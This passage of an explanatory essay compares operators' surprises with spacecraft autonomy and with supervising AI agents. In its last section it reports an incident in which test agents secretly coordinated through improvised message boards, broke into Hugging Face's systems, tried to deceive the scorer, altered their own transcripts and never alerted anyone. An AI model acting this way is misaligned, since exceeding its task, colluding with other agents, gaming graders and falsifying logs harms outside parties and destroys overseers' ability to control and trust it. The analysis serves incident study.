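The planning documents support a view between the two. Years earlier, the team had estimated that recovery would take about four days if a fault was new in flight, could be detected by the onboard software, and struck before the core sequence was in flash memory. All three conditions held on 4 July. Most of the top-priority observations began three days before closest approach, so the planners had scheduled the sequence to start four days before that to leave room for a recovery. A four-day recovery would have ended on 8 July, a day after the sequence was due to start but about three days before most of the top-priority observations.

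The overload still came at a bad time. The team had prepared a single procedure that would put New Horizons into its flyby mode and jump to the right place in the sequence, but it worked only if both computers already had the sequence in flash memory. The main computer overloaded while writing the copy that would have made the procedure usable.

### What the team gave up

The spacecraft could not make observations while in safe mode. At the first board meeting, Bowman asked Stern whether her team should try to save the observations planned for the next three days. Without consulting the other scientists in the room, he told her that anything except starting the flyby sequence on time would be a distraction. Writing and testing commands was taking most of the team's time, and his answer reduced the number they needed.

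The mission lost 30 (6%) of the 496 observations planned between 4 July and the end of the close approach period on 16 July. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reproduces the list that Stern read out: 16 images from the long-range camera, three of them for navigation, four colour observations, one measurement of surface composition, four atmospheric observations, and one roll of the spacecraft to measure its surroundings. These add up to 26, so three days of background monitoring by three instruments must account for the other four.

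Stern estimated the scientific loss at far less than 1%, because the team gave more weight to observations made closer to Pluto. The weighting favours his conclusion but is sensible, since the spacecraft would soon be about 100 times closer. A group of scientists checked each lost observation and found that, with one exception, a later one would do the same job better.

The exception was a search for undiscovered moons, planned for 5 and 6 July, when the spacecraft was still far enough away to photograph all the space around Pluto. It would have been several times more sensitive than the previous search, but *The New Horizons and Hubble Space Telescope Search For Rings* (2017) confirms that the spacecraft never carried it out. The mission's other images showed no new moons, and nobody knows whether the cancelled ones would have.

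The team also reran the interrupted compression. Stern said at the briefing that this had saved all the data, and he makes the same claim about the 63 pictures in his book. But Bowman's paper reports that part of one data set was unrecoverable. Her account is later and comes from the people who handled the data, so it is probably more accurate.

### Avoiding the overload

Fountain told reporters that the spacecraft would never again compress a lot of data and write to flash at the same time, and that the flyby needed no more writes to flash. The rule changed the schedule but not the computer. The recovery had required both jobs again, so the team had to do them at separate times. The Deep Space 1 review board had treated known bugs in much the same way.

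Such a rule protects only against the combination it covers. For other faults during the flyby, the mission relied on encounter mode. Hersman and colleagues explain that in this mode the spacecraft handles every fault itself and continues its sequence. It can enter safe mode only after leaving encounter mode or when a preset time runs out. Fountain estimated that after a computer fault New Horizons would be back on its timeline in about seven minutes. The planners spaced critical observations at least that far apart and scheduled backups for the most important ones.

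The same missing heartbeat would therefore have had a different result three days later. Before 7 July, controllers had time to help, so it made sense for the spacecraft to stop and wait. But the busiest part of the flyby lasted 22 hours, about two and a half signal round trips, and the spacecraft would have missed most of it if it had waited for instructions.

### A correct mode change that nobody expected

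This anomaly resembles the mode reversions that Boeing 737 pilots described to Sarter and Woods, such as the switch out of vertical speed mode when a climb is too steep. The APL team asked the computer to do two jobs that it could not do together, and the software switched to a configuration that protected the spacecraft. In both cases the operators' own instructions triggered the protection, which worked as designed. Bowman's paper calls the spacecraft's switch "the nominal response". Her team was surprised that the conditions for it had arisen, and that this had happened ten days before the Pluto flyby.

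A pilot surprised by a mode change has better information than the New Horizons team had. A reversion puts a new label on a display, and the other instruments keep working. On New Horizons, the mode change shut off the transmission that carried all the telemetry, so the first sign of it was the loss of signal. Sarter and Woods found that pilots could take minutes to notice when an indicator vanished. The APL team noticed immediately, because it was watching for confirmation of the upload and a screen showed a loss of lock on the signal. But the team could not tell from the silence whether an antenna in Australia was misconfigured, a computer had switched or the spacecraft had been destroyed.

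The APL team included Bauer, who wrote the rule, whereas few pilots can turn to the person who wrote theirs. Many of the pilots whom Mauro and colleagues questioned could not explain what their automation had already done. Bauer could say what the software would do next and how long it would take, so the team could time the silence instead of worrying about it.

The delay may also have kept the team from responding hastily, as the pilot flying Asiana Flight 214 did. Nothing the APL team sent at 1:54 p.m. could have reached New Horizons before 6:19, so the team lost little by first finding out what had happened.

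Ten days later, New Horizons went silent for more than 21 hours, compared with 77 minutes on 4 July. This silence was planned, because the spacecraft could not observe Pluto and point its antenna at Earth at the same time. The last data before closest approach arrived at 11:17 p.m. on 13 July, and the next signal arrived at 8:53 p.m. on 14 July.

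## The Triton rehearsal and Perseverance's onboard planner

The New Horizons team could tell what its spacecraft should be doing from a fixed list of commands, which a spacecraft with an onboard planner does not have. In a JPL study, Castano and colleagues worked out how a ground team might operate a spacecraft with such a planner and rehearsed the work on an imagined tour of Neptune and its largest moon, Triton.

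Conditions at Neptune make an onboard planner attractive but also make its operators' work hard. Light takes about four hours each way, the radio link carries little data, a flyby of Triton is brief, and some of the things scientists want to see do not last. If a camera caught a new plume, an eruption of gas and dust from the moon's surface, the spacecraft would have left long before anyone on Earth could ask for a closer look. In one of the study's eight scenarios, the planner interrupts its mapping of Triton to photograph a plume, then rearranges the remaining mapping to lose as little coverage as possible.

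### When unexpected no longer means wrong

Suppose the ground team asks for pictures of three sites, A, B and C, and the spacecraft returns only A and C. If it was following a fixed list, something went wrong at B. If it was using a planner, it may have dropped B to photograph a plume or to make up time after a camera restart, and the scientists would have approved of either. It may also have dropped B because of a bug, and the missing picture alone would not show which of these happened.

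Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, write that small changes in the spacecraft or its surroundings can produce drastically different schedules that all do what the operators wanted. Conversely, they write that a planner can mask a failing part by planning around it. If a battery were slowly losing capacity, the planner might drop the least important observation on each flyby. Every schedule would look reasonable, and only someone who checked the battery readings would find the fault.

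If Deep Space 1's agent had been free to reschedule its engine shutdown, the missing command might have been a decision rather than a failure. To tell the two apart, the people reading the telemetry need to know what the people writing the goals intended. On past missions, these two groups mostly built their own tools with little coordination.

### Sending goals and predicting outcomes

In the proposed workflow, scientists send goals with priorities, and a goal can be conditional, such as photographing a site again only if the onboard detector finds a plume there. The priorities have to be explicit because the planner must use them to choose between targets four light-hours away. Castano and colleagues note that on current missions, teams work out the relationships between goals in discussion and don't record them formally. The team ranks its requests, which can exceed what the spacecraft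 can do, and the planner fits in as many as it can.

The ground team first runs a copy of the planner on the most likely version of the flyby to see whether the goals conflict. It then uses Monte Carlo simulation, running the flyby thousands of times with values drawn at random from ranges the team entered beforehand. These ranges cover uncertainties such as the number of plumes, how long each activity takes and how often a camera fails. Each run records what the simulated spacecraft does.

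The software groups runs with similar outcomes, such as those that achieved the same goals, into clusters and lists them from most to least likely. Operators can open a cluster to see why its runs came close to a power limit, and adjust the goals. They repeat this until they are satisfied, then send the goals to the spacecraft.

When the telemetry arrives, operators look for the cluster that best matches it. They can then filter the event records to show only the events that the cluster did not predict and the predicted events that never happened. The Deep Space 1 team used its predicted-events file in much the same way, but it had one set of predictions instead of thousands.

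With thousands of predictions, however, some cluster will probably resemble almost anything the spacecraft does. A match is good evidence only if the telemetry also shows the conditions that produced that cluster. If the camera reset in every matching run, for example, the telemetry should include an event record of a reset. The simulations also contain only the variations that someone thought to enter, and nobody at Mars Global Surveyor would have entered missing limits on the solar arrays.

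### No plume, or a detector that misses plumes

Operators might still lack the evidence to explain a decision, because the limited bandwidth that helps to justify an onboard planner also limits what the spacecraft can send about the planner's reasons. Engineering data has to share that bandwidth with science data. Castano and colleagues expect that a mission often could not send every image its detector examined, or the full state of the spacecraft each time it replanned.

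They propose statistical inference, which uses models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and the planner to estimate what the telemetry leaves out. Their example is a spacecraft that looks for plumes on Triton and reports none. There may have been no plume, or the detector's signal threshold for reporting one may have been too high.

This example uses invented numbers. Before the flyby, the team thinks there is a 5% chance that the detector's threshold is too high, and it expects a plume at 70% of the sites the spacecraft will check. A detector with a good threshold finds 90% of the plumes at those sites, one with the threshold too high finds 10%, and neither ever reports a plume that isn't there.

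With a good detector, the chance of a "no plume" report at one site is 0.30 for a site without a plume, plus 0.70 × 0.10 for a plume that the detector misses, which makes 0.37. With the threshold too high, it is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.93. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the threshold is too high after one such report is

(0.05 × 0.93) / (0.05 × 0.93 + 0.95 × 0.37) = 0.12

The most likely explanation is still that there was no plume, and the team would have little reason to worry. But if the spacecraft reports the same result at every site it checks, and the sites are independent of one another, suspicion grows quickly.

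| Sites checked, all reporting no plume | Probability that the threshold is too high |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 68% |

None of the four reports is surprising on its own. Operators who checked only whether the result of each flyby was acceptable would say yes every time.

The answer depends heavily on how common the team thinks plumes are. If it expects one at only 10% of sites, four reports of no plume raise the probability of a bad threshold from 5% to just 7%. Scientists know little about how often plumes occur on Triton, so even a correct calculation could mislead the team.

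Suppose that after four reports of "no plume" the team has the spacecraft send its image of one of the sites. If the image shows a plume, the probability of a bad threshold rises from 68% to 88%. If it shows bare ground, the probability falls to 46%. The team can therefore learn a good deal from one image, but it has to choose that image before the spacecraft deletes it, and the image takes the place of other science data.

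The software that Castano and colleagues built does this kind of reasoning over many linked quantities. It connects each unknown, such as whether a plume existed at a given moment, to the relevant measurements and models, then finds the combination of values that fits best. It can also consider whether a threshold that ground controllers commanded ever took effect. Considering that kind of possibility might have saved Mars Global Surveyor, though someone would first have had to include it in the model.

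This approach works best with a planner that has explicit goals, because the model can then represent the reasons for its choices. Castano and colleagues concede that the approach can work poorly with planners that follow rules of thumb. They suggest running the actual flight code on the ground for those planners, as the Deep Space 1 team did with its twin planner. An exact copy reproduces the planner's behaviour more faithfully but provides less explanation of it.

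### Three days of rehearsal

To test the ideas, Castano and colleagues recruited six people to operate the imaginary spacecraft for three days. They spent one day choosing goals, one running simulations and sending the plan, and one reading the results. The participants played roles such as scientist, mission planner and data management engineer. The tools were click-through mock-ups, which a facilitator operated at the participants' request.

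The exercise began with telemetry from an earlier flyby, which showed an unexpected new plume. Photographing it again would conflict with the existing plan, and the plume might be gone by the time the spacecraft returned. The participants wrote a plan to photograph the plume only if the onboard detector found that it was still there. They then discussed the results of 10,000 simulations.

In 2% of the simulations, the spacecraft photographed all three targets the scientists wanted. The participants had already negotiated assuming this was impossible, because the rougher predictions they saw first did not show it. One scientist said a real team could spend a month arguing over which target to give up, then find that it had a chance of getting all three. The participants wanted the better simulations earlier, partly so that they could look for ways to make this outcome more likely.

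Another scientist agreed to add a new observation, which lowered the chance of their own observation happening from almost 100% to 70%. It was still likely to happen, but the scientist felt that the change had compromised it, and the group discussed ways to relax the plan without using autonomy. Some scientists found the percentages somewhat arbitrary because they came from models of places that nobody knows much about.

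Figures like these also change what counts as a surprise. A team that has accepted a 70% chance of getting an observation should expect to miss it three times in ten, so one miss is no sign of a fault, but four in a row would be a sign of one because the chance of that is less than 1%.

For the last day, the organisers injected a camera reset into the flyby. The spacecraft found the new plume and photographed it, but of the two older targets it captured only the less important one. A reset while the more important target was in view would explain this, although it looks like a prioritisation error by the planner. Participants compared the telemetry with the predicted clusters. One spacecraft engineer said that if the planner's own records had not arrived, stepping through the clusters could suggest what it had chosen until the team could "learn the real answer".

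That is a sensible use for the clusters, but the study can't show how well it works. It reports what participants said and did, but nobody measured how accurately they reconstructed the flyby, how long they took or whether they would have done worse with conventional tools. Two of the six came from the study team and already knew the scenario. One of them played the autonomy engineer, a new role for someone who understands both the planner and ordinary operations. Castano and colleagues later reported that early user studies showed how much this role helped, but in this rehearsal the person playing it had the advantage of knowing the scenario.

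The plan was also simple, and the study team expects more complicated plans to have about twenty clusters. The team had not yet connected the inference software to the displays, so no participant used the software to explain a decision.

In their 2023 paper, Castano and colleagues reported that a multi-day simulation, perhaps a later and larger one, showed that operators could "confidently interpret the autonomy's decisions". Confidence is easier to demonstrate than correct interpretation, and Sarter and Woods's pilots were unaware of gaps in their own knowledge.

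### What Perseverance's planner may change

The Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021 and has used an onboard planner for its daily work since 5 October 2023. Until then, it followed a master sequence, as earlier Mars rovers did, which fixed the times of activities, naps and heating in advance. Operators had to leave large margins because they could not predict how long activities would take. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study in which the Curiosity rover's activities used on average 28% less than their allowance. The spare time and energy were mostly wasted.

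The planner can start an activity earlier or later than scheduled. If the delay grows too long, the planner cancels the start and looks for another time in the day. It also decides when the rover sleeps and when its motors and instruments warm up. It makes a new schedule whenever the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, and at regular intervals. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, counts 10,688 rounds of scheduling over 656 sols (Martian days) up to 25 September 2025, or about 16 per sol.

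Operators still decide what each activity consists of and set a window of permitted start times for it. They can also forbid two activities from overlapping or make one depend on another. If D may start only once C has finished, and the planner never schedules C, D will not run either. If the rule is instead that C must have finished or not been scheduled, D goes ahead. An operator who finds D missing the next day may therefore have to look for the cause several activities earlier.

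The planner's scheduling method is deliberately simple. It takes activities in order of priority, places each one where it satisfies the constraints, and never revises a placement, whereas Deep Space 1's planner could undo earlier choices. This saves computing time on a 133-megahertz processor shared with other tasks. It should also make the planner easier to predict, since it doesn't search through alternative schedules.

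JPL introduced these freedoms in stages, starting with the kind of cautious test that Deep Space 1's developers had skipped. In 2023 the planner first ran the rover for about half an hour with dummy activities, then managed sleep and heating, and then ran a full sol of real work. In the first release for everyday use, activities could move in time but had to stay in order. The second release, in 2024, allowed reordering and optional activities, which run only if time and energy remain.

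### Comparing the plan with the sol

Under the old system, the plan was a good enough guide to what the rover had done. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* that this is no longer true, because the schedule on Mars can differ greatly from the one made on the ground. The telemetry now includes what has run so far and the planner's forecast for the rest of the schedule. A dashboard shows how the schedule for each activity changed through the day.

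Another tool copies the ground's plan and changes the times to match the telemetry. JPL calls the result the "as-run" plan. Downlink engineers use it to see what happened, and the team uses it to model power and to start the next simulation from the rover's last known schedule. An error in the reconstruction could therefore carry over into the next day's prediction.

The ground simulator is built from the rover's real flight software, but its results can still differ from the rover's. It has to use predicted battery charge and temperatures, and its activities take different amounts of time than the rover's, so it reschedules at different moments. Deep Space 1's asteroid file involved a similar mismatch, but here the team knows about it and can allow for it.

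The Triton study borrowed its simulation method from a tool for Perseverance, but the rover team did not adopt clusters of outcomes. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gave up an early idea of simulating every way the day might go. The team now simulates the most likely one and reacts to real problems, because the planning shift averages around six hours, which leaves no time to prepare for many different outcomes. It also rules out the largest differences in advance, so operators never return after a planned drive to find that the rover has drilled a rock instead.

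This works because most of a rover's activities can fit in only a few places in the schedule. Cameras mostly need daylight, and several instruments share one mast or one arm. It probably wouldn't work at Triton, where the planner is meant to respond to things nobody knew would be there.

### What surprised the operators

A planner can confuse people even if it rarely does anything dramatic. Hazelrig and colleagues write that operators who expect it to save energy cleverly "might be surprised by how 'dumb' the system actually is". Nine times out of ten, it starts an activity as early as its window allows, even when waiting would use less power. The team left the planner unchanged and taught operators to expect this. It also gave them a tool that calculates on the ground when an activity would use the least energy and passes that preference on in a form the planner can follow.

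Heating caused more serious trouble. A motor or instrument must be warm before use, and if the sol is colder than predicted, warming takes longer and pushes the activity later. If its window was narrow, the activity might no longer fit, and the planner would drop it. Operators first worked around this by hand, which was tedious and hard to teach. The planning software now detects any heated activity with less than 15 minutes of slack and adds a dummy activity 20 minutes before it, which makes the rover wake and begin heating early. According to Chien, this uses some extra energy.

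Other heating behaviour remained puzzling. The planner contains workarounds for limits in the rover's older software and hardware, and operators cannot see them. Hazelrig and colleagues admit that the rover therefore sometimes appears to break the laws of physics. The operators have the telemetry and plenty of time, but the model they reason with lacks the rule that would explain the behaviour. Many of the pilots who could not explain a VNAV descent had much the same problem.

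Some surprises were welcome. In the planner's first weeks, a drive ran 70 metres longer than predicted and freed a sol for other work. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes an optional film of dust devils that the rover recorded two hours earlier than planned. The earlier time was better for seeing them, and the scientist was delighted.

Optional activities also ran more often than the ground expected. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of these activities ran successfully. Hazelrig and colleagues noticed that they tended to run even when the ground's model predicted too little energy. Because that model is cautious by design, it mostly makes operators too pessimistic, whereas a well-calibrated model would err about equally in both directions. By March 2025 the team was still using three power models that did not agree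 with one another.

Caution on the ground can also make the battery harder to understand. The planner keeps the rover awake to stop the battery from charging past its limit. Waldram reports that these waking periods drain the battery further than the older method of burning off the excess. An operator who assumed that a rover saving energy would have a fuller battery could be wrong simply because the planner was working as intended.

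For about the first six months, an engineer called the OBP (On Board Planner) Chair sat with the teams that planned each sol and read the results. The Chair was the expert on the planner's behaviour and produced the as-run plan. The job resembles that of the autonomy engineer in the Triton study, but the rover team handed the Chair's duties to other engineers once people were used to the system. This suggests that a mission may need such a specialist mainly while its operators are learning, at least when the planner is as restricted as Perseverance's.

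The planner also had ordinary faults. Testing before the first release revealed 57 anomalies, and several of the critical ones involved heating. Between October 2023 and March 2025, the mission filed 159 anomaly reports, 25 of which involved the new system. Most of these problems were found before the commands reached Mars. Six concerned activities that failed, and Waldram attributes more than half of those to errors in the heating data that people had prepared for the planner. The team kept the planner despite the anomalies, but goes back to the old method for software updates, recovery from safe mode and the weeks when the Sun blocks communication with Mars.

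These reports cover problems that someone noticed and thought worth filing, and the people who built and run the system wrote the published accounts of them. None of those accounts gives a count of how often operators wrongly explained a schedule change. If the planner moved an activity for a bad reason but to a time that suited everyone, there might be no report of it.

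## Long-running AI agents, 2026: learning of actions from logs

Perseverance's operators follow one rover and have regular shifts in which to read its telemetry, while people who supervise AI agents may have hundreds of runs going at once and no time set aside to read about them.

An agent works in a loop. The model writes reasoning text, calls a tool such as a command line or web browser, and receives the result, repeating this until it finishes the task or uses up its budget. The log, or transcript, records these steps in order. A supervisor who watches the log as it appears, or has the agent ask permission before each tool call, is in much the same position as a pilot. But people usually give an agent a long task so that they can do something else in the meantime.

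There are also too many runs for staff to watch them all. In one set of tests in July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which retells a Fortune article, describes companies running tens of thousands of training exercises at once and relying on other AI models to monitor them. Staff can then see a model's scores rise without seeing how it achieved them.

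### Code arrives faster than people review it

The best figures on how much people check agents' work come from software, where an agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone is supposed to review before it is added to the project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times.

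| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

If these shares and the growth figure have the same baseline, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Most of the extra pull requests were reviewed by AI tools or approved without comment.

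The company is a single enthusiastic adopter, and its review habits may not be typical. Engineers did not undo merged changes more often than before, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this measure would miss many defects.

Public projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of the rest, agents alone had reviewed 59%. People therefore left a recorded review on only about 16% of the total, although maintainers may have looked at others without commenting. (The paper says that people and agents together reviewed 40% of the reviewed requests, but its own count gives 31%.)

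Researchers disagree about whether AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took people 11.8% more rounds to review. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Neither result suggests that reviewers save time on each request, so they can keep up only by reviewing fewer requests or reading less carefully.

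Reading every line of a pull request also reveals little about what the agent did along the way, such as which files it opened or which outside services it contacted. The log records these actions. None of these studies measures how often people open it, but people who skip the code seem unlikely to read the much longer log.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known surprise of this kind happened during those July tests. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program using one specified flaw. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off some of their safeguards. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other, but some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

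Two reports published on 26 August reconstruct what happened. One is OpenAI's technical report, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and read logs that the company provided.

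They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate by using a shared internal service as a message board. By 13 July the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
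|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Used an earlier message board during an ExploitGym run | OpenAI staff responded to an alert and traced it to the run, but advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared service, which they had already compromised | OpenAI found the compromise, replaced the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July |
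| 16–17 July | Kept using the message board | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert and began investigating |
| 20 July | Lost access as OpenAI began containing them | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. During the investigation, staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned it was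 responsible. The Asiana investigators matched two recorders from the same aircraft, but here each company held half of the record, and neither could identify the attacker from its half alone.

### An alert that arrived in time

OpenAI first took steps to contain the agents about nine days after they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. The agents had been writing down their plans on OpenAI's own computers the whole time, so neither signal travel time nor waiting for a communications contact contributed to the delay.

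Their new message board went up at about 23:00 Universal Time on 8 July, and the first successful intrusion came at about 04:40 on 11 July. The gap of nearly 54 hours was longer than the round-trip light time to Voyager 1. A person who had looked at the board during that time could have stopped the runs before the attack.

On 27 June, responders investigated the suspicious activity and correctly connected it to ExploitGym and to an improvised message board. This was most of the diagnosis, but they let the run continue. OpenAI writes that the board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. An internal team had already noticed similar behaviour around 26 May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

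On 27 June, the wait for a contact in the response-time formula was close to zero, but the ground work never finished. More alerts would not have helped unless somebody had the authority and a reason to stop the tests. The important alert is easier to pick out in hindsight, but the responders did not need to foresee the attack. The messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated were reason enough to stop.

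A spacecraft that enters safe mode stops and signals Earth, but the agents had no comparable habit. Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to what the others were doing. They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, but did not report it.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including every one that the investigators had identified as a main coordinator, and much of the attack ended. Nobody has established why. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended these runs, which would mean that the most effective intervention on OpenAI's side was accidental.

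### What the agents were trying to get

Accounts of the agents' motive changed as more of the record came out. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's August report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer, the program that grades each attempt, worked.

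Their explanation starts with a defect in the benchmark. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw cannot be used to break into the program. Agents given these tasks soon worked out how to produce a passing answer without doing the task. According to their reasoning text, however, they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject such answers. So they looked for a way to deceive it, and hoped that Hugging Face's private data would reveal how the scorer worked.

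OpenAI's scorer did not check the transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. The Asiana crew relied on automatic speed control that was no longer active, while these agents made the opposite mistake of working around a safeguard that had never existed.

To infer motives, the investigators had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment and tag each motive that appeared in the reasoning text. A transcript could have several tags. The motives included getting information about the scorer or access to it (97 transcripts), getting solutions or records of other runs (89), gaining credentials or shared infrastructure (66), and helping other agents (21).

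These counts do little to separate the two main explanations, since at least 86 of the 100 transcripts must have contained both. The case for the scorer as the main motive rests on a further step, in which an AI model picked a primary motive for each agent. It picked the scorer for about 60% of agents and the solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say that the distinction is often ambiguous and that they had no time to inspect the classifications carefully. The sample also includes agents that joined an attack already under way. One of the main coordinators wrote about retrieving the logs of earlier agents that had attempted the same task, which fits either explanation.

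Behavioural evidence supports the part of the account that both reports share. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This comparison doesn't rely on the agents' stated reasons, and it strongly suggests that being stuck led them to the board, though it doesn't show what they hoped to find at Hugging Face.

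The scoring rules may also have contributed. Financiarul reports on an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. By their account, an agent that could not solve its task received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat could not lower its grade. Fixing the impossible tasks and penalising cheating would both make sense whichever motive was stronger.

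### Reading a thousand logs

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even if each were only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than thirty years of full-time work.

They therefore handed most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third, summarising an incident in which an agent had disguised a harmful code change with an innocent description, did not make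 clear that this was deceptive.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst also created a conflict of interest, because it had taken part in the attack. The investigators say they could not rule out that it misled them. They saw no specific case of this but are not confident they would have caught one.

Results also depended on the exact question the models were asked. One search found that at least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria found about 50%.

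In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well automatic methods can find the cause of a failure from logs. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. The benchmark gives no accuracy figure for people because their annotations were the reference answers.

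The models in that experiment are far weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the experiment's percentages are out of date. But the task has also grown, from the log of one failed job to the logs of hundreds of agents that were influencing each other. Wijk and colleagues judged that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their analysis agents' errors. They also say they could not have done the investigation in six days without AI.

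People misread logs as well. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of some large project. On their third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name.

Safety limits may also stop a model from reading logs. Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, said that they prevented the company's usual closed AI model from analysing the attack, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. After trying several others, the company switched to an open model that it could adapt and run itself. The METR team ran into similar filters, which OpenAI turned off for them. A small company without such help could lose time during an attack.

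### Reasoning text as evidence

Spacecraft telemetry has nothing quite like an agent's reasoning text. The Triton planners wondered how to infer why a planner had dropped an observation, but an agent's log often appears to contain the reason in words. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Such a passage is good evidence that the model had registered the limits of its task, but weaker evidence that the other agents' example caused it to go on. The model might have continued anyway, and its own account of its behaviour can leave out things that influenced it.

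In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints into questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for newer ones may differ. The method remains useful because the researchers knew from the experiment, not from what the models wrote, that the hint had affected the answer.

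In the Hugging Face case, the agents often wrote frankly about cheating in their reasoning text. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents tried to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering that text. They suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on it. If so, investigators can't count on the same frankness from a model whose developer rewards or punishes what it writes there.

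Experiments can test causes that investigators can only infer from logs. After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. These results are preliminary, but they show that the setting made a large difference, which nobody could have learned from transcripts of one setting. The METR team could not run experiments on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away.

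### Logs that the agents had altered

The action logs were not always reliable, because some agents developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Every instance they found was a small, obvious test, and the agents' reasoning text suggested that the agents meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed more skilful tampering.

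OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This seems to conflict with the METR findings, which concern transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The company may have meant a different set of logs, or may not have counted harmless tests. Neither report clears this up, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on such logs in future.

Spacecraft also send false information about themselves. Mars Global Surveyor reported that a solar array was stuck when it had only reached the end of its travel. The orbiter's software had misdiagnosed the problem, not tried to make the telemetry look better. An engineer who doubts a sensor can usually check it against another, because a broken thermometer does not affect the voltmeter. If an agent can alter its own log, a second record helps only if the agent can't alter that one too. Hugging Face's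 server records were useful partly because they came from outside OpenAI.

### A richer record with different gaps

In other respects an agent's log is far better than telemetry. No narrow downlink limits it, so it can hold nearly everything the agent received and wrote, and readers can search it again whenever they have a new question.

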